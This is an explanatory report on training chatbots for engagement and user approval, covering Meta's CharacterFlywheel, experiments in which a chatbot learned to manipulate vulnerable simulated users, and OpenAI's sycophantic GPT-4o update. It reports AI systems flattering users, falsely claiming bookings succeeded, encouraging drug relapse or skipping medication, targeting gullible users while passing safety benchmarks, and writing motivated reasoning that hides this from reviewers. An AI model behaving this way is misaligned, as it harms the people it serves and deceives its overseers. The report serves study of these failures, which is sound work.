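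The labels depend on a guess about why people stop chatting. When Jaques and colleagues used conversation length as a reward, they gave the most credit to the last replies of a long conversation. The Chai team instead counted the last replies as failures because the user stopped after them. Neither rule distinguishes a user who left bored from one who left satisfied, so Chai's rule would count "Good night, sleep well" as a failure when the user then goes to sleep.

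### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger operation at Meta, which lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between early 2024 and spring 2025, the team built fifteen versions of the model behind these characters, starting from Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1. They tested the first seven mostly inside the company and released the other eight to the public. Their stated goal was to increase engagement.

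The team couldn't train on engagement directly because training needs to know, at least roughly, how a small change in a model parameter would change users' behaviour, and no formula gives that. So they trained reward models as stand-ins for engagement, used them to improve the chatbot, released it, collected new conversations and started again.

The most important stand-in was a preference model. Annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then chose the more engaging of two replies. The model gives each reply a score r, and training minimises this loss:

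Loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This loss is the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section, turned into a penalty. It is 0.31 if the chosen reply scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so minimising it pushes the scores towards the annotator's ranking. For cross-checking during evaluation, the team also trained a second kind of preference model that reads both replies together and picks one.

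The paid annotators were asked which reply was more engaging, so their judgements favour engagement just as the usage data does. Their choices also changed over time. A preference model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons in that month's batch of existing conversations, but on only 55.8% in November's. For comparisons made during live chats in November, it did no better than chance. The team therefore had to keep collecting new comparisons.

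Alongside the preference model, the team trained smaller models to predict user signals. One estimated the probability that the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Others predicted whether the user would give a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or written feedback. Each was a yes-or-no classifier whose loss was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the user actually did. The team eventually kept only the models for continuing and for thumbs-up, which had performed most reliably.

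The team used these scores in rejection sampling, which builds training data through best-of-N selection. For each prompt from real traffic, they picked a suitable model from a pool that included some too big to run in the product. That model generated several replies, the reward model scored them, and the best one went into the training set if its score passed a threshold. The chatbot then learned to imitate these replies, and also trained on other data for safety and general skills.

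Reinforcement learning came afterwards and trained the model on single replies. The algorithm takes a real conversation up to some point, has the model write several possible next replies, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Because it doesn't simulate the rest of the conversation, it is harder for the model to learn a plan that spans many turns, such as withholding something today to bring the user back tomorrow. The seven-day A/B tests that followed could still favour a version that happened to behave this way.

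### Breadth and depth

Nie and colleagues measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged at all. Depth is the total amount of engagement divided by the number of users who engaged at least once:

Breadth = (sum of each user's share of active periods) / (number of users)

Depth = (total engagement) / (number of users with any engagement)

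The paper doesn't fully specify what it counts, but it gives average daily participation and total messages sent as examples. Suppose that, of three users over seven days, one is active every day and sends 100 messages, one is active on a single day and sends 5, and one never appears. Breadth is 0.38 and depth is 52.5 messages. If the occasional user stops using the product, depth nearly doubles to 100, though nobody is sending more messages, and breadth falls to 0.33. A gain in depth is therefore hard to interpret without the breadth figure.

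Each A/B test typically gave 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the old one. These are the changes for the eight public versions. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a preference model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. The first win rate is for conversations from inside the company, and the second is for conversations with ordinary users.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal | Win rate, users |
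|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as successes, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The detailed figures are a little weaker. Version 8 lost breadth, though by less than the margin of error, and only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 had gains clearly above the margin on both measures. Even so, the trend is unlikely to be due to chance.

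Some of the gains came from new features. Letting characters make pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%. The next version, which could also send pictures unprompted and included other changes, added 2.1%.

The team used A/B tests to choose both which versions to release and how to train later ones. It switched reinforcement-learning algorithms after the new one raised breadth by 1.5%. Training on recent conversations instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6%.

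### What went wrong with version 12

On conversations with ordinary users, the preference model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, the highest figure of any release. But engagement depth among real users fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. A preference model is most reliable for replies similar to those annotators have compared. Reinforcement learning had pushed version 12 towards less familiar replies, where the scores were less reliable, and had found some that the model scored too highly. The new version's win rate of only 43.7% in the internal conversations was a warning sign.

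The team then decided that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a large gap between the internal and user figures should count as a warning sign.

There is little evidence for a ceiling of exactly 65%. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept within the limits, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user conversations and produced the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 was also above 65% and did very well. The gap between the two win rates seems to be a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12, which failed, and no more than 11 for any other version, but a single failure isn't enough to establish this.

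The ceiling also guards against only one kind of drift, in which the preference model's score rises but engagement doesn't. If version 12 had led people to send 20% more messages and regret it, its numbers would have looked like version 13's.

### Why thumbs-up made a poor reward

The team concluded, for four reasons, that thumbs-ups and further messages were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, although they might seem safer to train on than an annotator's opinion because they come from real users.

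Users often give feedback late. Suppose someone asks for birthday present ideas for their father. The chatbot asks about the budget, and the user answers without rating the question. The thumbs-up comes two turns later, on the list of presents. A reward model trained on this data learns to score long answers above clarifying questions. Asking the accounts clerk from the first section about her savings would have been the kind of reply that goes unrewarded.

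People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the reward model learns to score flattering goodbyes highly. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found after using thumbs-up data as a reward. Chai's labels have the reverse bias because they penalize whichever reply comes last, so a goodbye can score among the best or worst replies depending on which user signal a company chooses.

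The ratio of positive to negative feedback differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict ratings fairly well from the type of conversation, without learning anything about the quality of the reply.

The user's earlier mood also distorts the reward model's scores. If the user's previous messages are happy, a thumbs-up is likely whatever the chatbot writes next, so the reward model relies too much on those messages and too little on the latest reply. A company needs the scores to choose between two replies to the same message, and the earlier mood can't help with that because it is the same for both.

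After version 12, the team used the user-signal models only as extra scores when ranking replies for rejection sampling. This limits the damage, because the best of a few replies is still one the model was already fairly likely to write. But the biases remain. A warm goodbye still gets a better thumbs-up score than a clarifying question, and each new version learns from replies that earlier rounds of selection helped to shape.

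### Counting emoji

Reward models can also favour superficial habits, so Nie and colleagues monitored these. They wrote small tests for features of a reply, such as its length, its number of emoji, or whether it contained a phrase like "I feel like". They compared how often each feature appeared in replies that annotators chose versus rejected, and in replies that passed versus failed rejection sampling. If the preferred replies had many more emoji, the next model would probably learn to use more. The team also checked the chatbot's output after each stage of training, and discarded some comparisons in which the two replies differed too much in length or number of emoji.

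Counting features of replies caught real problems. At one point 4.1% of replies contained "OMG" and 3.2% contained "mind blown". Cleaning the training data and prompts cut repetitive phrases by 60% in live conversations. But somebody must think of a feature before they can count it, and some features, such as agreeing with people's worst opinions of their friends, are harder to count than emoji.

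One experiment showed that fixing the reward model may not be enough. Researchers deleted every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emoji could not directly raise the score. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

Nie and colleagues attribute the increase in emoji to the conversations used as prompts. Language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so if earlier replies contain emoji, the next one probably will too, and training can amplify the habit. They now clean the prompts as well. The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation, which is that the reward model may have given higher scores to gushing sentences, which tend to come with emoji even when the emoji are hidden from the reward model. Either way, hiding emoji from the reward model didn't stop training from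 increasing their use. The same could happen with flattery, which is much harder to delete from a text.

Nie and colleagues describe excessive emoji use as one of the faults of version 12, but the full results in their appendix show emoji in 16.7% of its replies on the internal test set, compared with 27.8% for version 1. The problem may have been limited to conversations with ordinary users, or to replies with many emoji each.

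### What the Meta team did not measure

The paper's appendices list results for all fifteen versions, covering engagement, win rates, refusals, reply style, language matching and standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, but none of these results measure users' well-being. Nie and colleagues name well-being as one purpose of the product, but they report no survey of satisfaction, loneliness, sleep or time spent with other people. The closest measure, the share of chatbot replies with positive sentiment, rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8, but it does not show how users felt.

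Without such a measure, the results show that Meta could raise engagement but not whether this helped or harmed users. Part of the increase probably reflects real benefit to users. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Later versions also refused fewer harmless requests and were much better at answering Hindi speakers in Hindi. People would reasonably use a product more after changes like these. But the 19.4% gain in depth could also include time that users would rather have spent differently, and the published data can't separate the two.

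Meta had safety classifiers, and testers who tried to provoke harmful replies, and these could block a version of the system that broke a rule. If a version broke no rule but left people worse off, no published measure would have shown the harm, and higher engagement would have counted in that version's favour.

The team was already assigning users to versions at random, so it could have collected some evidence without much difficulty by asking a sample from each group, a month later, whether they were glad of the time they had spent. The main drawback would have been having to keep the groups on separate versions for longer than seven days, in a project that released a new version roughly every month.

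## What models learn when user approval is the reward

Meta's team used predicted thumbs-ups only to help rank replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on user approval alone, over repeated rounds, and examined what it learned. It would be unethical for a company to do this with its own customers. In the experiment, other language models played the users, so the researchers knew what each user would reward.

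The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, it talked to a batch of simulated users, while a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers marked the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot to make replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down group less likely, and repeated the process with the new version. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits real thumbs data because it needs only single replies marked good or bad, and users seldom rate two answers to the same question.

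### Four kinds of conversation

For the experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated roughly 130,000 opening situations across four settings, enough that the chatbot never trained on the same one twice.

In therapy talk, the user describes a temptation and wants permission to give in. When one user, a chef who had once overdosed on heroin, wondered whether a small dose would get him through a critic's visit, the trained chatbot called it a great idea.

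In the booking task, the chatbot tries to make a reservation with a software tool that always fails, and the user can't see the error message. After training, the chatbot told one user that it had booked a table for their anniversary, although the restaurant's system was down. In other conversations, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong or tried to talk the user out of booking.

In action-advice conversations, the user is undecided about doing something harmful, and the chatbot's reply affects whether they do it. Simulated users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. In one example, a simulated transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medication. The chatbot suggested taking "a little break" and expressed delight when the patient did.

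The wording of political questions reveals the user's opinions, and the chatbot learned to agree with those opinions, however extreme. When asked whether change sometimes requires violence, it praised Stalin.

The simulated users' average ratings rose in every setting:

| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking help | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Action advice | 8.4 | 9.5 |
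| Political questions | 6.8 | 9.6 |

These ratings are the reward, and the size of their rise doesn't show how much harm came with it. Ratings for action advice rose by barely a point, yet the chatbot became much more likely to get users to take the harmful action. Ratings for booking help probably started so low because users tended to mark the chatbot down for honestly mentioning the error.

Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, except in some of its action advice and its tendency to agree about politics. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because the chatbot could find better-rated replies only through random variation, and its safety training discouraged the highest-rated ones. They suggest that KTO is good at picking up small differences. A slightly more indulgent reply earns a slightly better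 rating, so the next round starts with a slightly more indulgent chatbot.

Some of what the chatbot learned carried over to settings it had not been trained on. The version trained on action advice also claimed false success when the booking tool was broken, and its rating there was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the original model. The version trained on therapy talk scored 9.6 on political questions, about as high as the version trained on them. But training on political questions barely changed the ratings in therapy talk and slightly lowered them in booking help.

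### Finding the two per cent

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. This setup is fairly reasonable for booking help. Carroll points out in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the project, that nobody can check a booking in the moment, so a false confirmation can fool anyone. The setup is less reasonable for therapy conversations, because many people would prefer a hard truth to encouragement they know is bad for them.

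Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot validated a harmful plan, and the rest gave high ratings to compassionate, sensible replies. The chatbot also saw background notes on each user, like those a product with a memory feature might keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot's advice, and the others as independent.

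Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated into giving approval, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while behaving normally with everyone else. In one example, a restaurant owner has shouted at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. The chatbot offers to explore the causes of his anger if notes about him describe him as open to feedback, but tells him to shout more often if they describe him as believing the chatbot is infallible.

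The chatbot learned to look for vulnerable people, though nobody programmed it to, because doing so raised its average rating. The version trained only on gameable users scored 8.6 with them but 1.4 with independent users. In a population with 2% gameable users, treating everybody that way would average about 1.6, while the original model, which behaved sensibly with everybody, would average about 6.7. The highest average comes from doing whatever works with each group, and the chatbot could use the notes to tell the groups apart. A chatbot could learn by the same process to be brief with people who like brief answers.

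The average rating would also have been a poor warning. Training with 2% gameable users raised the chatbot's rating from 4.3 to 6.5 among those users and from 6.8 to 7.1 among the other, independent users. Weighted by group size, the overall rating rose from about 6.7 to 7.1, and nearly nine-tenths of that rise came from the independent users. A company watching the average would have seen a modest improvement and been mostly right, because the chatbot had become a little better for 98% of its users.

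The researchers ran follow-up experiments to test whether the chatbot needed the word "gullible" in the notes to identify which users to target. Half the users in these experiments were gameable, but none were described as gullible. In one, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the gameable users faster than it had with the original notes. In another, there were no notes, and the two groups' first messages differed only subtly. In a third, the first messages didn't differ at all, so the chatbot had to infer the type of user from their next message. It made more mistakes in these last two experiments, where about 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others were harmful.

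In an online summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. If they are right, more users make the problem worse. Even if one user in a thousand rewarded harmful validation, a product with ten million users would have ten thousand such users.

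User approval differs from the paid annotators' rankings used to train InstructGPT because the model may have months of notes about the user judging its reply. Annotators can be fooled too, but the model usually has no information about which annotator will judge a reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Williams and colleagues compare the result of training on user feedback to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, the trigger is a type of user, and the model learns to respond to it from ordinary feedback.

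### What the benchmarks missed

Williams and colleagues ran three standard safety tests that a company might use to catch such a model before release. The first measures how much a user's stated opinion sways the model's answers to quiz questions. The second measures how much the model's feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution changes when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third has the model complete each unfinished sentence 25 times and measures how often at least one completion is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

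| Model | Swayed answers | Swayed feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The tests detected problems in the two settings where the chatbot learned blatant agreement. They detected none in the version that targeted 2% of its users, and the version trained on action advice scored as safer than the original model. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the scores further but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations.

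The benchmark questions don't trigger the behaviour because they don't come with notes about a dependent user. When a reader of the online summary asked what would happen if the tests included those notes, one of the researchers guessed that the scores would be much worse. That experiment would be easy to run, and a company could repeat it with the memory profiles it actually stores. But the tester would need to know which cues to include, and some, such as a favourite colour, are not obvious.

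Other benchmarks may be more sensitive. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a mixture of ordinary and biased users and trained an assistant on its own conversations with them and their feedback. It then tested honesty under pressure by establishing what the model takes to be true and checking whether the model contradicts this when given a reason to. In one scenario, the model is asked to reassure customers about a product it has been told is harmful. With 10% of users biased, the assistant became measurably less honest. This supports the main finding with a different set-up, and suggests the damage can appear outside the conversations that caused it if the test puts some pressure on the model.

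### Reasoning that fits the reward

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers sometimes read it for signs of problems. Williams and colleagues tried this with a version of the chatbot trained on therapy talk in which 10% of users were gameable. Its training had never included written reasoning. They gave it a private scratchpad and instructed it to state its goal, ask itself why it had that goal, and keep asking until it reached the root reason.

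One test user had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of falling asleep at work. When the notes about him described him as independent, the chatbot's scratchpad contained a plan to help him avoid a relapse. When they described him as dependent on the chatbot, the scratchpad contained a plan to avoid mentioning the drug's dangers, on the grounds that a therapist has a duty to make him feel worthy and hopeful.

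The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning), after the human habit of finding reasons for what one already wants to do. They tried to rule out any justification by adding a note that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took the drug. The chatbot reasoned that the doctors were wrong. Yet when they asked it in general terms whether recommending drug use is ever excusable, it said it never is.

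Open admissions of exploiting the user were rare in the chatbot's written reasoning. Much more often, the reasoning included a claim that the harmful advice was for the user's own good, often beside a plan to mislead them. However, these are selected examples, and the researchers acknowledge that the instructions were extreme. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produces its answer. The examples are therefore weak evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone, but decent evidence that developers can't reliably catch the problem by reading the reasoning.

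### How much the simulated users prove

The experiment's design guaranteed part of the result. The researchers instructed the simulated gameable users to reward harmful validation, made the booking tool fail every time, and arranged for people who took harmful actions to enjoy them. Like the loneliness simulation described earlier, the experiment can't show that real people behave this way. It is better evidence about the model, since it wasn't obvious in advance that a safety-trained chatbot would find the harmful replies by random sampling, or that it would confine them to one user in fifty.

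Williams and colleagues reply that the simulated users don't need to resemble most people. If a small minority of real users reward validation they will later regret, or can't see what the chatbot did, the targeting result applies to them. That seems right, but real feedback is also much messier than in the experiment, where every conversation received a rating on a consistent scale. Most real users rate nothing, and Meta's team found that thumbs-ups often arrive late or depend on the user's mood. A model would need many more examples to learn the same thing from such noisy feedback, though a large company has them.

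The researchers say they did not use real users because repeatedly deploying and retraining the chatbot would have been expensive and, with conversations about heroin, hard to justify ethically. They point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, done with real people and lower stakes, which found that training on annotators' feedback can teach models to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something dangerous involved some of the few companies publicly known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai. This link is suggestive at most, because companion apps may attract more vulnerable users and nobody has shown that the training caused those replies.

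The experiment's main limitation as evidence about engagement is that it rewarded approval, not long conversations or return visits. The chatbot gave a single reply in two of the settings, and the conversation lasted two turns in the other two. The experiment therefore can't show whether rewarding engagement would produce the same behaviour. The result might be milder, since a user who relapses or discovers a false booking may stop coming back, or worse, if the chatbot learned to make people depend on it.

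The researchers also tried rewarding conversations of up to ten turns. Training became unstable, and the extra length added little harm. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. That prediction is reasonable, but their multi-turn results don't support it yet.

### Other models and other training methods

Llama-3-8B was a small model even in 2024. The researchers repeated the training on three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose sharply there too. They had tuned the training less carefully for Gemma, so they regard those results as a lower bound.

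The results of the most direct follow-up are more complicated. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on therapy talk, action advice and political questions. Half the simulated users in each setting were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users.

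In therapy talk, larger models exploited gameable users less. The rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every step up in size brought a step down in exploitation. The correlation was +0.81 in action advice and +0.72 in political questions, where larger models exploited these users more. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features of the settings, including the chatbot's role and how openly the user's type was signalled. In therapy talk, the notes included the user's traits, which even a tiny model can read. In the other two settings, the model had to infer them from the user's writing, and larger models are probably better at that. Real users don't usually come with a description of their traits, so the results for action advice and political questions are more worrying.

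They also found that a reply didn't have to be harmful to be rated highly. In therapy talk, the larger models earned high ratings from gameable users while encouraging their bad habits much less, since warmth and attention to the person's situation could also raise a rating. Most existing safety benchmarks failed to predict which models would behave harmfully, but sycophancy scores predicted it well in action advice.

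The training method also made a difference. Eshuijs and colleagues had the model write five replies to the same message, then reinforced the better ones. If a model would almost never encourage a relapse, none of the five replies is likely to do so, and training usually has no such reply to reinforce. The original experiment picked the extremes by rating from a pool of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply with a high rating could enter the training data. A company that trains on its users' favourite conversations is closer to the original set-up, but it selects from millions.

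The follow-up strengthens the finding, because exploitation of gameable users appeared again with different models and another algorithm. It also shows that the amount of exploitation varies widely with the setting, and that a bigger model does not reliably exploit users more or less. Like Hu and colleagues, though, Eshuijs and colleagues simulated user feedback with a language model, and the models they trained came from the same generation as Llama 3 or earlier. Neither study can show how a current frontier model would respond to the approval of real people.

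## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained partly on the approval of real users. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Because the company published a post-mortem on 2 May, this is the best-documented case of a mass-market assistant drifting away from user benefit.

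### What changed in training

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each one, its teams often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into a single model. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial by themselves, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data.

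One change in the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also saw ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happens broadly.

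OpenAI didn't publish the weights or explain what the primary reward signal measured, so the numbers below are an invented illustration. Suppose the accounts clerk asks again whether she should quit, and the model writes two replies during training. The total reward for each is:

R = P + wU

Here P is the score from the primary reward signal, U is the score from user feedback, and w is the weight on that feedback.

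| Weight on feedback (w) | Careful reply (P = 8, U = 5) | Flattering reply (P = 6, U = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.4 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| 0.6 | 11.0 | 11.4 |

The careful reply scores two points higher on the primary signal and four points lower on feedback, so the flattering reply gets the higher total once w passes 0.5. This happens even though the weight on the primary signal is the same in every row, because that signal has less influence on the result as the feedback term grows.

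Testing each change separately can miss the reversal. If three adjustments each raise w by 0.2, the careful reply still scores higher after any one or two of them, and scores lower only after all three. The real changes fit this example less neatly, because memory and fresher data aren't weights on a reward.

Many replies would rank the same however the reward weighted pleasing users against helping them. If someone asks for a spreadsheet formula, one that works will usually score higher on both. Training changes the model most where the two conflict, and maths and coding tests contain few such cases.

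### The decision to release it

The updated model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions and covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health.

The update also did well in A/B tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Four employees said users preferred the replies of the standout version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

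The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the test measured users' approval and OpenAI had trained the model partly to win that approval. A model could pass by becoming more helpful or by learning to flatter users.

Experienced staff also talk to each new model before release, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some felt that this one was slightly off. OpenAI says these testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. However, a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that the team had found HH off, and the paper describes the model as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

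Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion wasn't part of formal testing. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But the two accounts leave different impressions of how much warning the company had.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, included a rule against sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but their work wasn't yet part of the process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. A standard test would probably have caught flattery this blatant, since such tests detected open agreement in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

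Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that the decision came as the safety workforce was shrinking and after OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety testing. These changes may have made the company less cautious in general, but more time for the existing tests might not have helped here, because none of them measured the problem.

OpenAI had to weigh good test results against some testers' unease. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

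### Release and rollback

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Georgetown Law collected worse examples, including one in which a user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

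Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. According to Georgetown Law, the OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects on behaviour. The new rewards may therefore not have been the only cause.

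The restored version, known as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained that the "last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. They report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. After the rollback, hundreds of millions of people were still using a sycophantic version, though a less extreme one.

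Somewhat oddly, users in the A/B test liked a model that the public mocked. One explanation is that the test averaged everyone's reactions, while the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users. Another is that users enjoyed the compliments until they noticed that everyone got them. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

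### What OpenAI promised

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback. It also planned to train the model explicitly away from sycophancy, let more users test versions before release, and offer a choice of default personalities.

In the post-mortem, OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems, including those of personality, deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes run an opt-in trial before launch. OpenAI had told users little about the April update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in future and explain their known limitations.

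Letting testers' judgement block a release addresses the mistake most directly, because OpenAI overrode that judgement in April. The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to assess without knowing how OpenAI would measure it.

In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered it safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

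### Local user preference optimization

OpenAI seems to have started drawing on user preferences well before the April update. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

People involved in the training told the newspaper that OpenAI called the method LUPO ("local user preference optimization") internally. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed a user two replies and asked which was better. OpenAI then trained GPT-4o on what it learned from those choices. InstructGPT's training was similar, but 40 contractors compared the replies instead of the users who asked the questions. Users know better than contractors what they wanted, but they are also the ones being flattered and often can't check the answer.

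According to Schechner and colleagues, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science or reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Flattery may not explain this result, because the new versions may have been better at everyday tasks that a science test doesn't cover, such as drafting an email. The votes alone are not enough to distinguish better help with such tasks from a more pleasing manner.

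The success led engineers to keep relying on user signals in later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. One person described the risk as training a model to share users' preferences, then using it to "max out the score". Meta's team ran into this failure with version 12 of its character model, when the preference score rose but engagement fell. At OpenAI, both rose. Someone who worked on GPT-4o called the rise in daily active users a "'wow' bump", much more than a small but statistically significant one.

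These accounts come from unnamed people, and OpenAI's response was that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. It also told the newspaper that it had adjusted its training to stop user feedback from becoming too powerful. (By December 2025 Altman was asking staff for "better use of user signals" again.)

The Journal's reporting is compatible with the post-mortem. Side-by-side choices and thumbs ratings are different data, and OpenAI may have added a reward based on thumbs ratings to a model already trained on side-by-side choices. Such earlier training would help explain why GG was sycophantic before HH existed. But anyone who read only the post-mortem could easily conclude that training on user approval began with the April update.

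### Did OpenAI train for time spent?

It is well established that user feedback contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI said so against its own interest, and the Times reports that teams examining HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published a comparison with the same update trained without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

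Several lawsuits go further and allege that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose, to keep people talking. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, alleges that OpenAI designed sycophancy to draw users into "deeper and deeper conversations", which provide training data and sell subscriptions. A wrongful-death suit from the same month, Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep users "hooked and engaged". Eight more states sued in October, arguing that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to build trust, then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it focuses on safety and has "industry-leading" protections for different ages.

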